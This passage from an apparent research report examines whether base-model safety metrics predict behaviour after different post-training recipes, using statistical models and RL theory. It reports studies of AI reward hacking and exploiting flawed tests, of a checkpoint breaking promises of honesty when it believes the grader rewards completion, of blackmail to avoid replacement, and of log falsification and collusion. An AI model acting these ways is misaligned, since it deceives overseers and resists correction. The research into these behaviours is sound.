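Base model A is the better choice before SFT and B before reinforcement learning. A metric gives each base model only one score, so it can't rank them correctly for both recipes. A large interaction between base model and recipe is therefore a reason not to report a single correlation for all recipes.

Some interactions between base model and recipe leave the ranking of the models unchanged. Suppose two assistants comply with 40% and 20% of harmful requests after light SFT, and with 4% and 2% after safety training. The gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 2, which is an interaction in the statistical model. Analysing the logarithms of the rates removes the interaction here, because one assistant complies twice as often as the other under both recipes. An evaluator should therefore also count how many pairs of models change order between recipes.

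Real training also produces interactions between base models and post-training recipes. In the experiment by Elcock and colleagues, RLVR clearly changed the results for only 3 of 60 combinations of model and alignment measure, all of them with Llama 3.1 8B. Baines and colleagues found that midtraining on the charter raised one model's rate of following the charter by 34 percentage points after SFT, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

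With only one run per combination, nobody can tell an interaction from noise, because both appear as an unexplained difference in a single result. Repeated runs solve this by showing how much the result varies when the base model and recipe stay the same. With four base models, three recipes and two runs of each combination, the test compares:

F = (interaction sum of squares / 6) / (sum of squares between repeated runs / 12)

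The divisors are the degrees of freedom, (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 for the interaction and 12 × (2 − 1) = 12 for the noise. If there were no interaction, F would exceed 3.0 less than 5% of the time. An evaluator who can't repeat every combination should repeat a few under each recipe, since reinforcement learning may be noisier than SFT. These repeats don't include the noise from pretraining, so an evaluator can't use them to show that a difference in how two base models respond to post-training comes from their training data.

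### One metric, three recipes

The next example shows how averaging over recipes can hide a failure. A metric ranks four base models from safest (1) to least safe (4), and the evaluator puts each through three recipes:

| Base model | Metric | Light SFT | Preference training | Heavy RL | Average outcome rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.67 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.00 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3.00 |
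| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.33 |
| Rank correlation with the metric | | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 |

After preference training, B and C swap ranks, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. After heavy RL, the squared differences add up to 10 and the correlation is 1 − 60/60 = 0. The metric then orders three of the six pairs correctly, the same as guessing would on average.

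The models' average ranks across the three recipes match the metric's order exactly. This is because the rankings under the two lighter recipes are mostly the same as the metric's, and they outweigh the ranking under heavy RL. A developer who saw only the correlation of 1.0 might choose model A for a product that will go through heavy RL, even though model A ranks third under that recipe. The average is of little use to the developer because the assistant they ship will be trained with only one of the recipes.

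In the statistical model of these results, the base effect accounts for only 38% of the variation in outcome ranks. Every recipe has the same average rank, so there is no recipe main effect, and the other 62% is interaction and noise.

A validation should report the correlation for each recipe and present the lowest as prominently as the highest. The lowest needs an uncertainty interval, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to fall below the true value. If a metric had a true correlation of 0.8 under each of five recipes, the lowest of five independent estimates, each from eleven models, would average about 0.6. The estimates would differ less from one another in a crossed design, where every recipe is applied to the same base models.

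With four base models, even a fall from 1.0 to 0 could be due to chance. Repeating the RL runs would show whether these four models really rank in that order after heavy RL, but finding out whether the metric usually fails under that recipe requires more base models.

### The order of training stages

Two recipes with the same data and doses can give different results if their stages come in a different order. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested this with DPO on four existing assistants. It measured outcomes with ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky, such as raising a patient's medication without a stated dose. A judge model scores each attempt separately for safety and helpfulness.

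Plaut trained the assistants for safety alone, for helpfulness alone, for one and then the other in both orders, and for both at once. The study measured how much of the safety gain survived later helpfulness training:

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness alone)

A value of 1 means that helpfulness training did no damage to the safety gain, and 0 means that it erased the whole gain. The average was 0.84, and individual models and settings ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. When safety training came second instead, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain persisted on average.

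An evaluator should therefore treat each order as a separate recipe, especially since developers differ in whether they put DPO or reinforcement learning first.

The study's use of three seeds is worth copying, as is its use of one judge model to choose the training pairs and a different one to score the result, which kept the assistants from doing well merely by learning one judge's quirks. But the study covers only DPO and one benchmark, and the assistants had already been through their developers' post-training. Plaut also couldn't rule out that the helpfulness training was too weak to do much damage. The result conflicts with many studies in which later fine-tuning made models refuse fewer harmful requests, perhaps because using tools carefully and refusing harmful requests are different kinds of safety.

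### Following individual test items

An average can stay the same while the individual answers change. Suppose a base model and the assistant trained from it each choose the misaligned action in 30 of 100 dilemmas, but only 10 of those dilemmas are the same. Post-training has then changed the answer to 40 dilemmas. The base model's rate predicted the assistant's rate, but it would be hard to attribute that to a stable tendency.

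*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after post-training, recording which questions each model went from getting right to getting wrong, and the reverse. Instruction tuning made many models lose some correct answers about culture and general knowledge but gain many in mathematics. A single average over all the tests would have hidden both changes. Larger models lost fewer correct answers.

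Some answers change only because the model was guessing. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many by assuming that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among k options. If a is the share of correct answers, the expected share that goes from right to wrong by chance is:

(1 − a_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

They subtract this from the observed share. For the unfiltered model from Tice and colleagues, the rate of misaligned answers to two-option questions fell from 44.7% to 33.5%. Guessing alone could turn 0.447 × 0.335, or about 15%, of the answers from aligned to misaligned.

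This correction assumes that a wrong answer is a failed guess, which is doubtful for safety because a misaligned answer may be a real preference. A more reliable baseline is the number of answers that change when the same model is tested twice, with the options reordered or the wording slightly changed the second time. Only changes beyond that number are evidence that post-training had an effect.

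In a crossed design, the evaluator can record these changes for every recipe. If reinforcement learning mostly changes the answers about shutdown and leaves those about honesty unchanged, a metric built from the honesty questions might still work, though this would need testing on new models. Reading a sample of the changed answers is also worthwhile. Harmon and colleagues did this for a mathematics model that seemed to have forgotten a great deal, and found that it was mainly failing to follow the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages.

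### What the design costs

A crossed design is expensive if the developer trains every base model from scratch. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models cost about $35,000 to train, including post-training, at $1.75 per processor-hour, so ten would cost about $350,000.

The variants with an extra final stage of 1 billion tokens were far cheaper than a full training run, because each started from an existing base model. The full run covered 550 billion tokens, so at the same cost per token each variant would take about 36 processor-hours, or $65, plus the cost of writing the documents. SFT on about 4 billion tokens would cost around $250, and DPO took only five hours on six processors.

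With base models this cheap, reinforcement learning takes up most of the budget. A rough plan might allow $250 for each SFT run, another $100 for DPO, $1,000 for RLHF and $5,000 for long RLVR, though the RLHF and RLVR prices are assumptions. Taking one variant through all five recipes would cost $6,600. Twelve variants would cost about $80,000, including $60,000 for RLVR.

When there are only a few base models, adding another is usually more useful than adding a recipe. A new base model adds a point to the correlation for every recipe, whereas a new recipe doesn't narrow the confidence intervals for the existing ones. Going from 12 base models to 24 reduces the standard error of Fisher's z from 0.33 to 0.22. Adding a recipe is more useful when there are already many base models, or when none of the recipes resembles the one the developer plans to use. For example, testing 24 base models only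 with SFT would provide little evidence about an assistant that will go through long RLVR.

If all twelve variants come from one base model, the result may apply only to that model, so it would be better to make four variants from each of three base models. Late training also can't substitute for a change made throughout pretraining, because the timing of the alignment documents affected how the models ranked after post-training.

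Baines and colleagues used a shortcut called grafting for their reinforcement learning test. They midtrained a base model, calculated how each weight had changed, and added those changes to the weights of the developer's finished assistant. This avoids running general post-training on the midtrained model, but the effect of that post-training is what a validation is meant to study.

Testing also takes compute. Plaut used about 20 processor-hours for each of 480 training configurations, or 400 processor-days in total, to study one benchmark with models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

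### Which recipes researchers have tested

Most safety studies that compare base models use one main recipe, sometimes followed by extra fine-tuning. The table also includes OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which tested one recipe with reinforcement learning. Four other studies in the table applied several recipes to each of several models, but they didn't start from base models or didn't measure safety in the usual sense.

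| Study | Starting models | Recipes | Behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 11 base models | SFT then DPO, with further fine-tuning in some tests | Answers to AI safety dilemmas |
| Sam and colleagues | 4 base models | SFT with safety data, then mathematics | Harmful compliance |
| Maini and colleagues | Several versions of one base model | Safety training, then mathematics | Harmful compliance |
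| Shang and colleagues | 4 base models | Safety training, then mathematics | Harmful compliance |
| OpenAI | 3 versions of one base model | SFT and RLVR without safety data | Dilemmas, conversations and agentic tasks |
| Baines and colleagues | Many midtrained versions of 3 base models | SFT with different mixes of examples; RL on a fourth model | Choices in a fictional task |
| Itzhak and colleagues | 2 base models | SFT on 2 datasets, 3 seeds | Cognitive biases |
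| Bhatia and colleagues | 4 base models | SFT on 2 datasets; 3 preference methods | Stances on social issues |
| Plaut | 4 assistants | DPO for safety, helpfulness or both, in different orders | Safe use of tools |
| Elcock and colleagues | 4 assistants | SFT, SFT with a KL penalty, and RLVR | 15 aspects of alignment |

None of these studies tests many independently trained base models under the full series of post-training recipes. Tice and colleagues have the most useful set of base models for testing a metric, but they left out reinforcement learning. Their extra fine-tuning suggests that the recipe matters. After more training on harmless multiple-choice questions and code, the models' misalignment rates mostly stayed where they had been after post-training. After training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four models tested became broadly misaligned, including the one trained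 on alignment documents throughout pretraining.

Baines and colleagues come closest to a crossed safety experiment. But their many model versions come from only three base models, the recipes in the main comparison are all forms of SFT, and they ran most combinations only once. They also set out to test midtraining, not to find a base-model score that predicts behaviour after post-training. A developer could begin a fuller experiment with the models Tice and colleagues have released, since pretraining, the most expensive part, is already done.

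## Why a metric can hold after fine-tuning and fail after reinforcement learning

A metric that correctly predicts how base models will rank after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) could still fail after reinforcement learning (RL). SFT trains every model on the same example responses, but in RL each model learns from responses it wrote itself, so two base models can go through the same training recipe and learn different things. The models from Tice and colleagues would be good candidates for testing whether a metric still holds after RL.

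### Why fine-tuning tends to preserve an order

SFT pulls models towards the behaviour in the examples. Suppose 1% of the examples contain misbehaviour, and SFT closes 80% of the gap between each model's misbehaviour rate and that 1%. Two base models that misbehave 40% and 20% of the time would end at 8.8% and 4.8%. Their original rates would greatly overpredict misbehaviour after SFT but would still rank the models correctly.

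Real models don't all close the same share of the gap, so their order can change even after SFT. The examples also have little effect on how a model responds to prompts unlike them, and the base model's tendencies probably matter most there.

### How reinforcement learning changes the odds

Many RL methods reward good responses but penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, π₀, which is usually the SFT checkpoint. The penalty is the KL divergence between the trained model π and π₀. For each prompt x, training tries to maximise:

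average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If r(x, y) is the reward for response y, the best possible solution is:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition of π*, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the trained model, and the divergence in the second is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

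RL therefore multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose misbehaviour earns Δ more reward than good behaviour, perhaps because the automatic check accepts a faked result. If p is the probability of misbehaviour, its odds are p / (1 − p), and training changes them to:

odds after = odds before × exp(Δ / β)

With Δ = 1 and β = 0.2, the factor is e⁵, or about 148.

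Suppose base model A misbehaves half the time on 4% of prompts and almost never on the rest, for an average of 2%. Base model B misbehaves 1% of the time on every prompt.

| | Rate before RL | Odds before | Odds after | Rate after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, on 4% of prompts | 50% | 1 | 148 | 99% |
| A, on all other prompts | about 0% | about 0 | about 0 | about 0% |
| A, average | 2% | | | 4% |
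| B, on every prompt | 1% | 0.01 | 1.5 | 60% |

A developer who chose B for its lower average would get an assistant that misbehaves 15 times as often as one built from A. This is because the rate on A's few bad prompts can at most double, while B's rate can rise on every prompt. If each model's rate had been the same on every prompt, multiplying both models' odds of misbehaving by the same factor could not have changed which one misbehaved more often.

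The calculation assumes that SFT left both models' misbehaviour rates unchanged and that misbehaviour earns the same extra reward on every prompt. If misbehaviour instead earned that much less reward than good behaviour, RL would divide the odds of misbehaviour by 148. A would end at 0.03% and B at 0.007%, which is the order the metric predicted. If the reward didn't depend on the behaviour, neither rate would change.

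A's misbehaviour on its other prompts also has to be very rare. If the rate were 0.1%, A's average before RL would still be only 2.1%, but its average afterwards would be about 16%.

Real training usually stops before it reaches the formula's solution, and it can only reinforce responses that the model produces. With eight responses per prompt, B would misbehave at least once on about 8% of prompts, which gives the reward many examples of misbehaviour to act on. A would almost never misbehave outside its 4% of prompts.

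The least realistic assumption is that learning on one prompt has no effect on the others. A neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a model that learns to cheat on a few tasks may start cheating on the rest, as happens in emergent misalignment. A's final rate could then be far above 4%. The example shows that RL can reverse a ranking, but not how often this happens.

### Traits that spread along with rewarded answers

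RL can also make a behaviour more common when nobody intended to reward it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that this follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. Let s measure how strongly a response shows a trait, and let ω be the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. For a trait that is visible in the text, the equation is:

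change in average trait = Cov(ω, s)

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and one training step makes each correct answer 20% more likely and each wrong answer 20% less likely. If 40% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones contain flattery, the overall rate of flattery is 30%. After the step, 60% of answers are correct, and the flattery rate is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 20% = 32%. Flattery has increased by 2 percentage points, although the reward depended only on correctness.

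Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small assistant, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, using multiple-choice arithmetic. They trained it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each question came with a hint from the user. The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the training run, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. To measure sycophancy, they gave the models 512 other questions with wrong hints and checked whether the answer changed to match when the hint changed.

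Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. The sum of the covariances closely matched the measured change. All the runs started from the same model, so a sycophancy score taken before training would have been the same for each and could not have predicted which ones would become sycophantic. A description of the recipe should therefore include which behaviours the training tasks reward.

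The equation also implies that a trait can't grow in this way if none of the model's possible responses show it, because a trait that never varies can't correlate with anything. In practice, an evaluator can rarely tell a rate of zero from a very low one.

### Starting points that leave nothing to reinforce

RL needs variation between responses. If all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward, GRPO has no better ones to reinforce. For a model that solves a task with probability p, the expected variance of the rewards in a group of g responses is:

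p(1 − p) × (g − 1) / g

A model that succeeds 2% of the time fails all eight attempts on 0.98⁸, or 85%, of prompts, and learns nothing from them.

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, found that RL can reverse the ranking of fine-tuned models. They gave two base models for coding between 1 and 5.8 passes through the same SFT data, then trained each version with GRPO. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, more SFT raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt before RL but made the responses less varied. Versions with more SFT did worse after RL, with the best score for solving a problem within ten attempts falling from 81% to 48%. For the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, whose responses stayed more varied, the versions ranked the same before and after RL.

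Across 15 results, the first-attempt score before RL had a rank correlation of −0.75 with the best score after it. Entropy, a measure of how varied the model's next-word predictions are, had a correlation of +0.69. The first-attempt score was therefore at least as informative as entropy, but higher scores before RL tended to go with lower scores after it. Perplexity was similarly reversed as a predictor among the fifty variants trained by Zeng and colleagues. The 15 results come from coding tasks and two models. They suggest recording entropy alongside any safety metric, because a model with very uniform responses may barely change during RL, whether its behaviour is good or bad.

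### A test with alignment documents and heavier post-training

In March 2026, Tomek Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether the effects that Tice and colleagues found would appear in a stronger model trained to reason. They started with a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one version on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI (roughly 340 million tokens) and a second on the same number of documents about misaligned AI. A third version skipped this stage.

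All three models then went through SFT and RLVR on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden or strengthened the effect of the documents. The finished models scored similarly on science and programming tests, so differences in capability are unlikely to explain differences in their behaviour.

On the multiple-choice dilemmas closest to the training documents, the model trained on aligned documents did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The gaps between the three models were smaller than in the earlier experiment, and all three chose the aligned answer much more often. The gaps were smaller still on the textbook questions, which are slightly further from the documents.

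That order disappeared in OpenAI's seven chat tests, which included deception in conversations drawn from ChatGPT traffic and a scenario where the model could blackmail someone to avoid replacement. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly on five of the tests. The model trained on aligned documents did better on blackmail, but the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model without extra documents on all seven tests.

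The models also did not differ significantly on average across the agentic tests, which covered secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks. The model trained on aligned documents did best on tests of log falsification and collusion between agents but worst on one about verifying a long document.

A developer who had used the dilemmas to choose between the two sets of documents would therefore have gained nothing measurable on the agentic tests. The ranking on the written dilemmas held after RL but didn't carry over to conversations and tools, so RL didn't simply erase what came before. All three models had the same recipe, so the results can't show whether the ranking would have carried over under a lighter one.

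RL also improved the models' scores on every chat test except blackmail, even though the recipe contained no safety data. On the chat and agentic tests, this extra training had more effect than the choice of documents.

The experiments by OpenAI and by Tice and colleagues differ in several ways besides the use of RL:

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar to o4-mini, trained to reason |
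| When the model read the documents | Throughout training, in midtraining or in a final stage | In a separate stage after pretraining |
| Amount of text | About 5.5 billion tokens when used throughout | 340 million tokens |
| Post-training | SFT with safety examples, then DPO | SFT and RLVR without safety data |
| Main outcome | Two-option dilemmas | Dilemmas, conversations and agentic tasks |

Any of these could explain why the effect looked much weaker in the second experiment. OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that the documents might work better earlier in training. The easiest way to tell the explanations apart would be to train the existing 6.9-billion-parameter models with RLVR and test them on the same dilemmas before and after. A second comparison could keep the original training method and change only the test, from dilemmas to conversations.

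Oddly, Tice and colleagues' model that read misalignment documents throughout training became a better assistant than the unfiltered model. Similarly, OpenAI's model trained on misaligned documents sometimes did better than the one trained on aligned documents. OpenAI's tentative explanation is that both kinds of document make alignment failures more salient to the model, so it learns good behaviour from fewer examples during RL. If so, a base model's rate of misaligned answers would not capture this salience, because the two kinds of document push that rate in opposite directions.

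### The case that pretraining effects last

Geodesic Research, a British organisation that includes much of the team behind the matched suite, accepts that alignment pretraining is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" under the post-training that companies use. Its researchers still expect the starting point to matter. They argue that long RL on capabilities may be the main source of misalignment, and that misalignment learned this way may be hard to remove. If so, starting RL with a model that rarely tries bad strategies and is slow to learn them would be valuable.

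The odds formula supports part of this argument. If two behaviours earn the same reward, RL leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. Suppose a model has two tendencies that both produce honest reports, one because it values honesty and the other because it expects someone to check. If the first is three times as likely as the second when RL begins, it will still be three times as likely at the end, so only the earlier training could have set that ratio. The argument fails once the training includes tasks on which the two tendencies lead to different actions, because one of them will then usually earn more reward.

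Other supporters of alignment pretraining argue that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that further training easily undoes, while long pretraining builds a more detailed and durable picture of how an AI behaves. Their best evidence is that Tice and colleagues' models mostly kept their misalignment rates after more fine-tuning on harmless data. But this was supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't reward a model for discovering that misbehaviour works.

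Geodesic Research has begun a more relevant test. Its researchers train large open base models, mostly the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super, on different midtraining and SFT mixtures, then run RL on agentic tasks. They have largely stopped doing full pretraining runs because they found that midtraining could serve the same purpose and lets them study more capable models. If they publish results for many starting points, an evaluator could also use those results to test base-model metrics.

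### Evidence that the base model still matters

A metric can fail after RL even though the base model strongly influences the result. In experiments with models trained from scratch on known mixtures of open datasets, RL on mathematics made each model settle on one dominant output style, amplifying a pattern from its pretraining data. This happened with three different RL algorithms. However, models of different sizes settled on different styles even when trained on the same mixture, so a measurement on a small model could predict the wrong style for a large one.

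Chess allows a similar experiment with more control, because researchers can choose which games a model sees. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, applied SFT on written reasoning, then used RL on puzzles with a checkable answer. For a given amount of RL compute, pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) predicted performance after RL well. Models that had seen more pretraining data also improved faster during RL. The researchers found the same pattern with a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text.

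This is the best evidence that a measurement taken before post-training can predict performance after RL, but it concerns capability rather than safety. The same study also found that RL amplified correct moves the model already preferred on easy puzzles, but on hard ones it brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent after SFT. If misbehaviour follows the same pattern, a behaviour that an evaluator rarely sees before RL could become common on the hardest tasks.

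In *RL Excursions during Pre-training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues applied RL directly to checkpoints from different points in one model's pretraining. RL worked surprisingly early, and on harder problems, choosing pretraining data suited to the task improved RL results more than using a larger model did. A safety metric that mostly tracks model size would miss this effect of the data.

Measurements taken after SFT may be more useful than those on the base model. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026), which reports another chess experiment, found that several measurements on SFT checkpoints, including hallucination rates and reasoning quality, predicted performance after RL. Models that had learned to name the best move directly played best after RL, but their written reasoning often didn't match the move they chose. Models that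 had learned from sequences of several moves played about as well, and their reasoning did match. Because a performance score wouldn't show this difference, an evaluator who wants to predict honest reasoning should validate a metric against that outcome separately.

In RLHF, a base model can also influence the result through the reward model, which developers usually build from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten open reward models. Those built from Llama gave higher scores to language about agency, such as achievement and control, while those built from Gemma favoured language about communion, or connection with others. The difference appeared even when the researchers used the same preference data and training method for both, and it persisted as they varied the source and amount of data.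 The researchers traced the difference to the probabilities that the pretrained models assigned to words.

This complicates a validation that uses RLHF. If each base model has a reward model built from it, its values enter the training twice, through the starting weights and through the reward model. If all the base models share one reward model, training pushes every assistant towards the values of the base model from which that reward model was built. A shared reward model gives a cleaner test of the base models, but the evaluator should report which model it was built from and treat a change of reward model as a new training recipe.

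### How much reinforcement learning, and how varied

The amount of RL can change which tendencies a model has. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its responses. An honest model and a reward-seeking one behave the same when the grader rewards honesty, so the researchers had to change the models' beliefs about what it rewards to tell them apart.

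They took checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each checkpoint on synthetic documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. A second copy read documents with these preferences swapped. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

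| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader wanted honesty, and less honest when it believed the opposite. A base-model metric that predicts a single rate of dishonesty can't be right in both cases. A safety test in which the model expects a reward for honesty could make the late checkpoint look like an improvement. An evaluator who validates a metric after long RL should therefore measure the outcome under both beliefs, or at least check how much the assistant's behaviour depends on them.

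Across 14 coding evaluations, later RL checkpoints sided with the grader more often, although the strength of the trend varied. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, with no grader involved, the models' choices changed comparatively little over the run. The researchers also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to exploit flawed tests. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 points for the original model.

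An evaluator can't assume that reward-seeking will grow just because a training recipe includes RLVR. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR and found no such increase. This was a small project done during a training course, and Olmo and o3 are different models that received different RL, so the reason for the different result is unclear.

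The variety of RL tasks may explain some of the difference between recipes. *Physics of RL* proposes that training on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely, but its argument rests on a toy mathematical model rather than trained language models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a framework, developed with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common during RL. Such measurements could help test whether task variety has this effect.

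The variety of training environments could affect whether a metric holds. If a developer splits 1,000 training steps evenly across 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them is reinforced for 100 steps. With 100 environments, it is reinforced for only 10. A strategy that works everywhere is reinforced for all 1,000 steps in both cases. Reports of the RL dose should therefore include the number of different environments as well as the number of steps, since a metric validated on a long run of similar mathematics problems may not work for an equally long run on varied tasks.

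### When a relation carries over to a new recipe

Developers change their recipes often, so they need to know which parts of an old validation they can still use. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, who study causal inference, developed a theory of transportability for problems like this. Suppose researchers measure a treatment's effect in one city and want to predict it in another where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they only need to weight it by the second city's ages:

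effect in new city = sum over ages of (effect at that age × share of people of that age in new city)

An evaluator can do the same when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose an assistant lies about broken code on 5% of the tasks it can finish and 40% of those it can't. If 10% of the tasks in the validation were impossible, it lied on 8.5% of them overall. If 30% are impossible for a new group of users, the predicted rate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 40% = 15.5%. The evaluator has to measure the new mix of tasks but doesn't have to test the assistant again, provided its rate of lying on each kind of task hasn't changed.

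In Pearl and Bareinboim's method, researchers draw a diagram of what causes what and mark every part that works differently in the new setting. If the marked part is something like age, which they can measure before treatment, they can use the reweighting above. If it is the outcome itself, no amount of data from the old setting is enough in general, and they have to measure the outcome again in the new one. A new RL stage usually requires this new measurement because it changes how the assistant responds to each kind of task.

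Even then, the evaluator may not have to start again from the base models:

| What changes | What may carry over | What to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of tasks users bring | The assistant's behaviour on each kind of task | The share of each kind |
| The RL stage, with the same SFT | The relation between the metric and behaviour after SFT | Behaviour after the new RL, starting from saved SFT checkpoints |
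| The SFT data | The metric scores of the base models | Behaviour after SFT and every later stage |
| The base model used for the reward model | The metric scores and behaviour after SFT | Behaviour after RLHF |

The second row is the most useful for a developer who frequently updates the RL stage. They can save the SFT checkpoints from the original validation and run a few of them through each new version of RL. If the checkpoints keep their order, the old relation probably still holds. If they don't, the developer knows the problem is in RL, not in the earlier link between the base model and SFT.

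A developer can't use the theory to determine which parts of the diagram a new recipe changes. For example, a team might add coding tasks to RL and assume they won't affect honesty in conversation. The promise-breaking experiment suggests that this assumption needs testing, since RL focused on capabilities changed the circumstances in which the model kept its promises.

### Predictors that use the training data

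A metric calculated from the base model alone gives the same prediction whatever the post-training data, so it could not have distinguished between Soubki and colleagues' training runs, which all started from one model. A prediction could instead use both the model and the planned training data.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, do this without training the model. They run the planned examples through the model, record its activations at the last token of each one, and average them at each layer. If h is this average and a is the model's activation on a test question, they replace a with:

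a + α × h

The number α sets how strongly the data influences the model's answers. The model answers test questions in this altered state, and these answers serve as a forecast of its behaviour after fine-tuning.

The researchers chose datasets whose effects are hard to see by reading them. Some had shifted models' preferences towards pandas, the UK, New York or Ronald Reagan, although people and language models had filtered out any examples that seemed related. Others contained harmless instructions or computer code. The results for Qwen3-14B show how often the model named the favoured item or gave an unsafe response:

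| Training data | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda preference | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| UK preference | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Reagan preference | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York preference | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Instructions that mention safety | 40.8% | 47.3% | 41.9% |
| Instructions that don't mention safety | 40.8% | 52.1% | 44.9% |
| Secure code | 40.8% | 45.1% | 47.9% |
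| Insecure code | 40.8% | 44.9% | 45.4% |

The method predicted the direction of the change for every dataset except New York. For pandas and the UK, it also came close to the final rate, but it greatly underestimated the effect of the Reagan data. Neither searching for keywords nor asking GPT-4o to judge the data detected any of the shifts in preference. For the panda data, the method took 449 seconds of processor time, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning.

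Its predictions are less useful for choosing between datasets. It correctly predicted that all four instruction and code datasets would make the model less safe, but it ranked both instruction datasets as worse than both code datasets, when the reverse was true. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual unsafe rates is −0.6, and only two of the six pairs are in the right order. Four datasets are too few for a firm conclusion, and the actual rates differ by only 6 points.

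The researchers also reported the best result from a range of values of α. A developer who doesn't yet know the outcome would need a rule for choosing α. In the Reagan test, the prediction rose to about 20% at α = 2 but usually fell again at α = 3, where the model began to produce repetitive nonsense.

All these tests used supervised fine-tuning, where the training data exists before training begins. In RL, the model writes its own training data, so a predictor would have to use the model's responses and the rewards they would earn. The odds formula suggests a way to do this. An evaluator could sample many responses to each prompt from the SFT checkpoint, score each one for reward r and misbehaviour s, and calculate for each prompt:

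predicted rate = Σ s × exp(r / β) / Σ exp(r / β)

With enough samples, averaging this over all prompts would give about 4% for base model A and 60% for base model B in the earlier example, ranking them correctly where the average rate did not. Detecting misbehaviour that occurs 1% of the time would take hundreds of responses per prompt, and the metric would still not account for learning that spreads from one prompt to another. The evaluator should therefore compare the metric's predictions with short RL runs on a few checkpoints before using it to rank the rest.

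## Average rates and rare behaviours

Most candidate metrics are averages, and an average from a small test provides almost no evidence about behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 responses. Yet at that rate, the behaviour would occur about 100 times in a million responses from the finished assistant. RL could also make the behaviour common if it appears in the responses the model writes during training and earns a reward. Tail measures, which record rare or worst-case behaviour, may therefore predict the results of RL better than averages do.

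### What a clean test can rule out

If a base model misbehaves once in 10,000 responses and an evaluator samples one response to each of 320 prompts, there is a 97% chance (0.9999³²⁰) that all 320 responses will be harmless and the evaluator will record a rate of zero.

A clean result still sets an upper limit on the true rate. If each response has probability p of misbehaviour, the chance of n harmless responses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

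(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

For 320 responses the limit is 0.94%, 94 times the true rate. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the evaluator would need about 30,000 responses with no cases.

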